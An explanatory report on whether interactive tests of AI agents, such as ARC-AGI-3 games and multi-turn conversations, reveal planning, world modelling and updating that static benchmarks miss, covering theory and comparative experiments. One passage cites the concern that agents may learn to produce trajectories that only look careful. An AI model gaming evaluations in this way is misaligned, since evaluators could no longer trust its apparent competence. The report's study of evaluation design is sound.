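# Can interactive tests of AI reveal planning, world modelling and continual updating that static benchmarks miss?

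## Static tests, interactive tests and the three abilities in dispute

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, have been static. The system receives a fixed input and gives an answer, which a person or program scores, and nothing the system does changes the input it receives next. An interactive test puts the system in an environment, a program or real setting that responds to each action by changing state and returning a new observation. Researchers have used games, web browsers, simulated customers and code repositories as environments.

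Advocates of interactive tests say that such tests reveal abilities that static tests miss. The dispute centres on three: planning far ahead, learning how an environment works, and revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A system can earn the same score with a simpler imitation of each ability, so the definitions matter a good deal.

### A puzzle and a game

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a family of benchmarks run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the original puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small example, with numbers standing for colours:

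| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Worked pair | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Worked pair | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Worked pair | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with whichever colour is not 0, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Every cell must match. The solver gets all its evidence at the start and has no way to find out what would happen to a grid with two coloured cells.

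Now a game. In its documentation for developers, ARC Prize publishes the full code of a sample game, so one can work out exactly what each move does. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells and can press direction buttons or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules. Players of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game*, a game in the same format, get this instruction: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." A newcomer to the sample game might begin like this:

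1. The screen shows one coloured square on a plain background. The player presses "up", and nothing changes.
2. The player clicks on an empty corner. Again nothing changes.
3. The player clicks on the square. It vanishes, and a new screen appears with four squares.
4. The player clicks on one of the four. It vanishes, but the other three stay and no new screen comes.

After turn 3, the rule "click a square to win the level" fits everything the player has seen. Turn 4 refutes it, and "clear all the squares" takes its place, which is the rule in the code. The player got the refuting evidence by acting, whereas someone who had kept pressing "up" would still see the first screen.

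Real test games are harder than this. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, one of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The player moves up, down, left or right. To open the exit, the player must step on an object that changes the shape of a key until the key fits, and must get out before a step counter runs out. Level 2 adds refills for the counter, level 3 gives the key a colour, and by level 8 the player sees only part of the map. The only sign of success is that the next level begins. Sawtell-Rickson tried to write solutions by hand and noticed how much people infer without thinking, such as that a row of small purple dots at the top of the screen shows how many steps remain (*ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, 2025).

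### Agents, episodes and hidden states

The agent is the system being tested. An observation is whatever the agent receives in a given turn, such as a game screen or the output of a command, and the agent responds by choosing an action. An episode is one run, which ends in success, failure or when the budget runs out. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in an episode.

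An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, the software that formats observations, stores memory, supplies tools and passes on actions. The harness matters most in long episodes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the history no longer fits, the harness has to drop or shorten part of it.

The usual formal description of all this is the partially observed Markov decision process. It has five main parts:

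- *S*, the set of states. A state contains everything about the environment that affects what happens next.
- *A*, the set of actions.
- *O*, the set of observations.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the transition function: the probability that the environment moves to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the observation function: the probability that the agent then receives observation *o*.

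A complete specification also includes a starting state and a reward or success condition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observed" means that the agent receives *o* but never *s* itself. It must therefore choose actions based on its history, *h* = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), and the rule it uses to choose them, π(*a* | *h*), is its policy.

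In the clicking game the state is the level number plus the position, size and colour of each remaining square. The screen shows nearly all of that. What the newcomer lacks is *T*, the rules. One can treat unknown rules as a part of the hidden state that never changes, and then a single formula covers both learning the rules and keeping track of the situation. The agent holds a probability *b*(*s*) for each possible state and revises it after every turn:

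*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

Before turn 4, the probability is split between two rules, "one click wins" and "clear them all". The screen that follows turn 4 is impossible under "one click wins", so that rule's probability drops to zero. This calculation is a standard for what good updating would achieve, though as far as anyone knows, language models do not literally run it.

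A static question is the degenerate case, with one observation and one action, after which the episode ends. *T* never comes into play.

### Degrees of interaction

Several cases fall between the grid puzzle and the game. It helps to check whether the agent's action affects the next observation.

In a scripted dialogue, every system gets the same questions whatever it answers, so *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) classes such a dialogue as sequential, not interactive. A system's early mistakes may still mislead it later, because its answers stay in its context. If a person or a simulated user responds to what the system says, the system's questions help determine what it finds out. In environments with lasting state, an early action can also open or close options much later, because a deleted file stays deleted and spent money stays spent.

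The number of turns and the use of tools are therefore poor guides to whether a test is interactive. Xuan and colleagues count a short task as interactive if a tool's result changes what the system faces next. They exclude a model's private reasoning and tool calls that serve only as hidden computation. They also require the evaluator to use the trajectory as evidence. Ordinary usage is looser and covers any test in which the environment responds, even if the score depends only on the final result.

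### Planning, world models and updating

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for their effects many steps later. A player of ls20 has to consider whether the next target is within reach and whether enough steps will then remain to reach the one after it. Carrying out a given plan, however long, is a different ability. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that keeps the two in separate programs. A planner works out a sequence of actions. An executor, which cannot plan, sends them to the game, compares each new screen with the predicted one, and stops at the first mismatch.

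A long episode is weak evidence of planning, since the agent may be following a recipe or taking steps that are each obvious from the last. A task can also seem to need more planning than it does. Sawtell-Rickson saw how ls20 could require a very complex planning algorithm, but found that even the hardest level did not need one.

A world model is the knowledge an agent has learned that lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions, including ones it has not tried. The video generators that companies also sell as "world models" are not part of this dispute. Rodionov's agent writes its knowledge as a Python program that anyone can read and run, whereas other systems store theirs as numbers inside a neural network.

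From the outside, a memorised policy is what looks most like a world model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human play. It predicts nothing, and a change to the starting layout could make the recording useless. Rudakov and colleagues built an agent that keeps a graph of every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there, and heads for the nearest untried action. Because the games are deterministic, the graph gives the exact result of repeating an action. It can't predict the result of an untried action, so it is not a world model by the definition above, yet the agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the benchmark.

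A program can fit every past observation and still be wrong. Rodionov's system checks that the agent's program reproduces everything recorded so far, but when observations are few, many different programs pass. After turn 3 of the clicking game, for example, both candidate rules would pass. The system therefore also prompts the agent to keep simplifying its program, because a simpler one may work better on later levels.

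Continual updating means revising beliefs and behaviour as evidence arrives, and keeping what was learned for later use. Much of the confusion about it concerns how long the learning must last. Rodionov's agent carries lessons from one level of a game to the next, but each new playthrough starts with a fresh agent and an empty workspace. Its scores are therefore evidence about updating within a playthrough, not about learning across playthroughs. The term "skill acquisition", used in much of the ARC literature, adds to the confusion because it sounds like lasting learning. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC puzzles, explains that the term means inferring a rule within one task, not continual learning.

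How long the lesson lasts also depends on where the agent keeps it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) separates improvement that changes a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from improvement during use that leaves them unchanged. A lesson in the context window lasts until the harness clears the window, while one in a file of notes lasts as long as the harness keeps the file and shows it to the model. A lesson in the weights is available wherever the model is used, though later training may damage it.

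Learning can be temporary or lasting whether it happens in a model's weights or in its context. The ARC Prize guide describes entrants who briefly retrain a model on the worked pairs of the puzzle it is about to answer, so the model learns in its weights within a single static task. An agent that reads its old notes at the start of a new game learns across episodes without changing its weights.

### Weak and strong forms of the claim

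The weaker claim for interactive tests is that they show planning, world modelling and continual updating more directly than static tests do. The stronger claim is that static tests cannot show these abilities at all.

One good static test of world modelling would refute the strong form but not the weak form. For example, a test could give a system the log of someone else's first four turns in the clicking game and ask what will happen when the player clicks the last remaining square. This question is fixed, its answer can be scored, and it bears on whether the system has worked out the rules. It doesn't test whether the system would have thought to make the revealing click itself. Evidence for the weak form would have to establish that interactive scores pick up differences between systems that static scores show less clearly or miss.

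The argument goes back at least to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which Chollet set out the thinking behind ARC, the benchmark he created. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the test tasks differ from its training. On this view a high score means little by itself, because developers can achieve it by building in knowledge or giving the system enough practice. ARC's grid puzzles were an attempt to measure instead how little experience a system needs, by giving only a few examples of each rule, but Chollet already listed their closed format among their weaknesses. He suggested that a better test might let the solver request new inputs, try answers and receive feedback, with the score depending on how much feedback it needed. Chollet called this a "more direct" measure,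 which is the weak form of the argument for interactive tests.

ARC Prize's 2025 web page announcing the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3*, comes closest to the strong form. It says that static benchmarks "do not have the bandwidth required to measure the full spectrum of intelligence", and lists exploration, memory and the discovery of goals among the things interactive tests add. Read strictly, even this falls short, since a test that misses part of the spectrum may still measure the rest. The Foundation's 2026 report on the benchmark, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, concedes this when it describes modelling, one of the four components it sets out to test, as inherited from the earlier, static puzzles. The other three are exploration, goal-setting, and planning with execution.

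The Foundation had another motive, because its static puzzles were becoming less useful as tests. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given puzzles as bare numbers, referred to the numbers by ARC's colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The Foundation takes this as a sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. That inference seems fair, but it supports creating new test material, which can still be static. As Xuan and colleagues point out, a benchmark that keeps replacing its fixed questions and scoring the final answers is still not interactive.

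Their paper is the most general statement of the case from 2026. It is a position paper that argues about what evaluations can support, without an experiment showing that interactive tests reveal more. It describes any evaluation as a procedure *E*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the evidence the evaluator accepts and *Y* is the resulting judgments. In what the paper calls response-centred evaluation, *X* contains final answers. In interactive evaluation it also contains trajectories, so *E* can judge how the system explored, what resources it used and whether it recovered from mistakes. The main example is a pair of coding agents whose patches both pass the hidden tests. One agent isolated the fault and recovered from failing tests, while the other produced a brittle fix. The example is only partly convincing, because a reviewer could often see from the patch alone that a fix is brittle. Recovery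 from a failed attempt is a better example, since the final patch may not show it.

Xuan and colleagues also criticise existing interactive benchmarks. They mapped a representative set, which they don't claim is exhaustive, and found that many benchmarks collect whole trajectories but score only final success. Coverage was thinnest for tests that combine tools, users, memory and changing environments, which are the most natural place to look for learning across episodes.

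They also reply to several objections. One is that interactive tests are expensive and favour large laboratories. They agree, and say that a static test is better whenever the input and final output already contain the relevant evidence. Another is that an interactive score reflects the harness as well as the model. They accept this too, but answer that people often want to know about the assembled system. They add that researchers need to report the harness and hold it constant when comparing models. A third objection is that agents will learn to produce trajectories that merely look careful. They propose scoring what happened instead, for instance by breaking something on purpose and checking whether the agent repairs it.

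They therefore firmly support the weak form, writing that interactive evaluation should supplement static tests where interaction is part of the ability in question. That criterion applies differently to each of the three abilities. Planning does not always require interaction, since a tester can state the rules of a game in full and ask for a sequence of moves. Keeping what one has learned does not always require it either, since a fixed series of related puzzles, given in the same order to every system, could show whether the later ones get easier. Interaction looks hardest to replace where the agent has to decide for itself which evidence to collect, as the player did with the click on turn 4.

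## What theory says interaction can reveal

Static tests could in principle show planning, world modelling and updating, despite the strong claim that they cannot. An agent's policy π(*a* | *h*) assigns actions to histories. A tester could cut recorded histories off at some point and ask the system what it would do next, which is a static question. If the recordings covered every possible history, the answers would determine the whole policy, and watching the agent play could add nothing.

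There are too many possible histories to include them all, though. With four moves to choose from, even a game with no element of chance has about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, so any set that someone can build is a small sample. A sample from competent players leaves out most incompetent play. An agent that plays for itself makes its own mistakes, and each one can take it to a history that no competent player has produced.

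### Recorded histories and the agent's own mistakes

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions, so researchers in that field met this problem early. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a system that picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Over *n* steps, each with a loss of at most 1, the system's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *n*²ε. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

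Now let ε be the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most *u*·*n*·ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *n*. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, *u* may be as large as *n*, and this bound is no tighter than the earlier one. Both bounds hold for any policy, however it was trained, so they apply to testing as well.

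Ross and colleagues also give a formula, which they credit to Kääriäinen, for the errors of a system that writes the digits 0 1 0 1 and so on, working out each digit from the one before. In a static test, the system is given the correct previous digit and gets the next one wrong once in 1,000 times. When it writes on its own, it uses its own previous digit, so after one error every later digit is wrong until another error corrects the sequence. If ε is the error rate in the static test, the expected number of wrong digits out of *n* is *n*/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ⁺¹)/(4ε).

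| Digits written | Errors the static score suggests (*n*ε) | Expected errors when writing alone | Upper bound (*n*²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 160 |

Ross and colleagues proposed training a system by running it, asking the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. A tester could build a static test the same way, but it would cover only that agent's mistakes. A different agent would make different mistakes, and the tester would have to run it to find them.

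The squared bound depends partly on how one scores the recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) confirms that the bound is tight when ε is an average over single steps. It also considers the chance that the system disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole episode. This chance is the same whichever of the two is in control, because both see the same history until they first disagree. The system's expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the range of the total payoff, with no further penalty for length. In the digit example, the chance of any slip in a 100-digit recording is 9.5%, so the system will get at most 9.5 digits wrong on average when it writes alone, and the actual average is 4.7.

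This strengthens the objection, because recordings of an expert can guarantee good live performance. But the guarantee is useful only for agents that copy the expert closely. In the clicking game, a player who clears the four squares in a different order from the recording disagrees with it at once and still wins. Live episodes can also distinguish an agent that gets back on course a step after leaving the expert's path from one that never does. The recording method gives both the same score if they leave the path equally often, because it ignores everything after the first disagreement.

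### Small error rates over many steps

The usual calculation for long tasks assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the task fail. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success per step | 50% horizon | Success on 100 steps |
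|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.995 | about 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue that gains which look negligible on short tasks can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point to a static score but doubles that length.

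Under the formula's assumptions, single-step questions can separate two such models at least as clearly as long episodes can. Running each model through 100 episodes of up to 100 steps would produce about 37 successes for the weaker model and 61 for the stronger. Asking each model 10,000 single-step questions would produce about 100 errors for the weaker model and 50 for the stronger. If errors were independent and fatal, *p* would determine success at every length, and static questions could measure *p*. The case for long episodes therefore depends on the ways in which the formula fails.

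Recovery is the most important of these. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance of success becomes (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, repairing half the errors raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138, just as making half as many errors would. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 693.

In some tasks only the final state matters, and the agent can undo a mistake at any time. For example, an agent might break something with probability 0.01 per step and, while something is broken, fix it with probability 0.2 per step. The chance that nothing is broken then settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task runs. A static test that asks only for the next step in healthy situations would give this agent 99%. It would give the same score to an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate but cannot fix them, and so has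 only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. Repairs take time, so under a tight limit on actions, success would again decline somewhat as tasks get longer.

Errors may also make later errors more likely, which would make success fall faster than *p*ⁿ. Measured results are mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models' step accuracy is not constant, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that geometric decay was the best of three fits in 28 of 36 model-task combinations.

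Success rates at different task lengths are a poor guide to which of these processes is at work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents face a roughly constant risk of failure per unit of task length, and took this as a hint that they recover badly from mistakes. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. A constant risk would make it only about 3.1 times shorter. Ord now thinks the risk falls as a task goes on.

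*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9 in half the tasks and 0.999 in the other half, a third of all runs fail in the first ten steps, but only 18% of the survivors fail in the next ten, although no task has become safer. Evidence of recovery has to come from the trajectories themselves, which show both the error and the repair.

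### What competence implies about a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts well must have a world model.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent sees the full state. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible actions such as permanently deleting a file. The agent receives goals built from simple parts, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state at the next step". Each goal is a sequence of these parts, or several sequences joined by "or", and its depth *d* is the number of parts in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *d*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

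Take any transition probability *q* = *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The theorem states that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of *q* with an error of at most

√( 2*q*(1 − *q*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. For example, a sticky door might open on 70% of pushes. The tester doesn't know this figure but has an agent that is competent in the door's environment. The tester gives the agent an either-or goal: press red first and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press blue first and then have it open more than *k* times. The agent should press the button for the more likely outcome.

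| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Competent first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

The agent switches to red at *k* = 7, so the procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, ten, to get 0.65. With 100 pushes, an optimal agent switches at 70, and the estimate is 0.695. A goal with *m* pushes has depth 2*m* + 1, so for an optimal agent the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 with ten pushes and 0.046 with 100. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error with 100 pushes is still at most 0.065. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition function.

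The tester reads only the agent's first action under each goal and never has to watch the agent carry it out, so each query is a static question. This counts against the strong claim. Interaction still matters to the argument because the tester has to know that the agent is competent, and success in live interaction is the natural evidence for that.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal ("be in one of these states at the next step") while its choices put no limit on any transition probability. Suppose pressing red and pressing blue are equally likely to open a door. An agent told to open the door in one step can press either and be optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. More generally, an agent with a one-step goal only needs to know which action is best. A static question can ask about a goal many steps away, so the result is about one-step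 goals and does not apply to all static tests.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of up to 50 pushes, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But all the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without one acquire one.

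The theorem also has little to do with long-horizon planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part. In that proof, an agent can meet the goals as well as any other by moving at random after its first choice, because the goals have no deadline and random movement eventually leads back to the door. The agent only has to get the arithmetic behind the first button right. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking time. Richens and colleagues say that the model exists in the policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

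### Good play with a wrong model

The theorem requires an agent to be competent over far more goals than real tests set. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) says the proof needs a number of goals on the order of the number of pushes, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. For the 20-state environment at 50 pushes, that is about 100,000 goals. A game such as ls20 has vastly more states but sets only one goal per level. Nayebi relaxes the theorem so that good average performance over the goals is enough, but notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

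Work on value equivalence describes what an agent can get away with when its goals are few. A planning agent often evaluates a state with the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that comes next:

𝓑[*v*](*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′) ].

Here *v* gives each state a value, γ discounts future value, and the average is over the policy's actions and their outcomes. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for a given set of policies and value functions. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions doesn't need to distinguish between the two models. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left.

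If the functions have to be the actual values of policies in the environment, some wrong models still qualify even when the set includes every policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues prove this in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) for environments with features that never affect reward. For example, if clouds drift across the background of a game, a model in which they jump about at random can still predict every reward correctly, and the best plan in that model is also the best plan in the game. An agent using the model could earn a perfect score without being able to predict what the next screen will look like.

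This is consistent with Richens and colleagues, whose agents must also handle goals about the clouds, such as "press the button when the cloud is over the tree". The movement of the clouds matters for a goal like that. A high score on a game with one objective is therefore evidence only about how well the agent models the parts of the environment that affect that objective. To learn about the rest, a tester has to set more goals or, as in some newer tests, question the agent directly about the environment it has explored.

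A model can also be wrong about things that do matter. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices instead of screens. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on two control tasks and the game Breakout. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, the less accurately the learned models evaluated it. Searching with the model still improved play, partly because MuZero steers its search towards actions it already favours, where the model is more accurate. The agents could score well even though their models predicted unfamiliar behaviour poorly, and this report's definition of a world model covers actions the agent has not tried.

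### Intervening and observing

Interaction has one advantage that more observation cannot match. Suppose a game contains a lamp and a gate, and a long recording in which nobody touches either shows these frequencies:

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 45% | 5% |
| Lamp dark | 5% | 45% |

The lamp may be a switch that usually opens the gate, or an indicator that usually lights up when the gate is open. Both explanations fit the table exactly, so a longer recording of the same kind would not help tell them apart. A recording that showed one changing before the other might give a hint, but a hidden timer that drives both could produce the same delay.

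Now the player lights the lamp by clicking on it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation do(*X* = *x*) for forcing a variable to take a value rather than observing it. In the recording, the gate is open in 90% of the frames with a lit lamp, whichever explanation is right. After do(lamp = lit), the gate should be open 90% of the time if the lamp is a switch, but only 50% of the time if it is an indicator, because forcing an indicator doesn't change what it indicates. One click followed by a closed gate favours the indicator by five to one. Five clicks, each followed by an open gate, favour the switch by about 19 to one, if the gate's state is independent from one trial to the next. To tell an indicator from a hidden timer, the player has to force the gate open instead and look at the lamp.

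The inference assumes that the click acts only on the lamp, but transition probabilities alone do not contain that information. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore be optimal at every goal in an environment without knowing which of two variables in the same state causes the other.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which performs well across a large enough range of such changes, such as someone wiring the lamp to stay on, must have learned an approximate causal model. Their theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it does not apply to games. Such decisions are in effect static questions, so the theorem suggests that a static test could require causal knowledge if the tester varied the conditions enough.

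A record of someone else's experiments can also show whether the lamp is a switch for the gate or only an indicator. The chance that the gate is open after do(lamp = lit) does not depend on who clicked, so a log of ten random clicks is as informative to a reader as to the person who made them. The reader does need to know which changes were clicks and what led the player to make them. If an experienced player clicks the lamp only on hearing a motor that is about to open the gate, and the log has no sound, the gate will open after every click and the reader will wrongly conclude that the lamp opens it. Random clicks avoid this problem, and so do clicks whose reasons appear in the log, because the reader can then compare cases in which those reasons were the same.

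Coverage is the harder problem, because players run experiments to answer their own questions, and a reader of the log may have different ones. If the player only clicked the lamp, the log won't help a reader decide between an indicator and a hidden timer. A tester can add the missing experiment once the doubt is known, but which experiment is worth running next depends on what the agent believes at that moment, which will differ between agents.

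## The same models tested in static and interactive form

Theory doesn't settle how much difference interaction makes in practice. To find out, researchers can give the same models the same tasks in static and interactive form, changing as little else as possible. Few experiments come close to this, and some of the most quoted comparisons fall far short of it.

### Instructions in one message or several

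The cleanest comparison comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which took 600 instructions from static benchmarks and split each one into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing Python, querying a database and solving school maths problems. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

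Each of 15 models received the instructions in three forms, ten times each: the original, the original split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces sent one at a time. With the list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average. With one piece at a time, they lost 39%. Both split forms contain the same pieces, so the splitting explains little of the loss. The models also had an advantage in the conversations, because they could propose an answer after any turn and the conversation stopped as soon as one was correct.

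Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). Scores on the better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then build on it.

A follow-up experiment suggests how much the models' own earlier answers lower their scores. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the ordinary conversations and 76.6% when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. It scored 90.9% when it got the list with no conversation before it, about 14 points higher than with the final message. As in imitation learning, the system's own earlier mistakes put it in a worse position.

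The experiment mainly tests updating within an episode. It provides little evidence about planning or about choosing what to find out, because the user eventually reveals everything if the conversation goes on long enough. A script that gave the pieces in a fixed order would probably produce much of the drop, and Xuan and colleagues would class such a script as sequential, not interactive.

The conversations barely changed the overall order of the models. Averaged over the five tasks that all 15 models attempted, the rank correlation between original and piecemeal scores is about 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Single tasks can look very different. On the task of writing commands for other software, Command A fell from 98.5% to 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%. Both had scored near the maximum on the static version, which left it little room to show a difference between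 them.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a breakdown in communication between user and model, not a lack of capability. They report a method that reduces the drop substantially. If they are right, the models still serve users badly in such conversations, but the low scores are weaker evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

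### Coding problems with the details removed

In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) made a static test interactive by hiding information. They took problems from three coding datasets, APPS, LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduce each problem to a single sentence. Ten models wrote code from these summaries, with up to five attempts at each problem. After each attempt, a simulated user, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commented on the code. The models did not have to ask for anything, because the simulated user always pointed out what was wrong without being asked.

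The user gave four kinds of feedback in separate runs. The table shows the average share of test cases passed. In the "no user" runs, models criticised and revised their own code.

| | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Summary, no user | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Summary, one-sentence feedback | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Summary, paragraph of feedback | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
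| Summary, suggested code changes | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Summary, reworded question | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

The relative performance of models changed less between the static and interactive settings than Pan and colleagues' word "radically" suggests. They measure the distance between two rankings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). For suggested code changes, the distance from the static ranking was between 0.22 and 0.35, which for ten models is an average of one to two places per model. Some models moved four places on LiveCodeBench, but the top models mostly stayed near the top. Some of the movement may also be due to chance. With only 70 LiveCodeBench problems, a model that passes 70% of the tests could have a standard error of up to five and a half points, enough for models with similar scores to swap places.

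The two settings differ in more than interaction. The simulated user saw the full problem and a correct solution, so it could help with the programming as well as fill in missing details. That may be why models did better on APPS with feedback than with the full problem. The models also had five attempts in the interactive setting instead of one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the ten models tested, but it also wrote the summaries and played the user. For LiveCodeBench, which came without reference solutions, Pan and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved at least once in two tries, and this must have helped its static score.

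The experiment tests whether a model can use a correction. Each new attempt started from only the latest code and comment, so the model didn't need to remember what it had learned in earlier rounds. Making a problem interactive also doesn't remove contamination. Pan and colleagues suggest that reworded questions worked badly on LiveCodeBench because most models had not seen those problems in training, whereas on older datasets a model may recognise the original problem from the rewording.

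### Puzzles that need questions

In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model has to ask questions to get the information it needs. The main test has 46 short, strange stories, each with a hidden explanation that the model must work out. A judge model is given the explanation and answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The model being tested has 20 rounds and can use each one to ask a question or propose an explanation.

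All six models scored 0% without any questions. With questions, scores ranged from 4.3% for Qwen3-max (two puzzles) to 30.4% for Gemini 3 Flash (14 puzzles). Gemini 3 Flash improved from 17.4% with five rounds to 30.4% with 20, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-max hardly improved with more rounds.

The 0% is not very surprising, because the designers picked stories that leave out what a solver needs. It shows that the models needed more information, but they might have got it from someone else's questions. A static version could give every model the same transcript of 20 good questions and answers and ask for the explanation. If a model did much better with the transcript than with its own questions, it probably chose its questions poorly. If it failed with both, the problem would be in combining the evidence. Yue and colleagues report no such control, so their scores do not separate these two problems.

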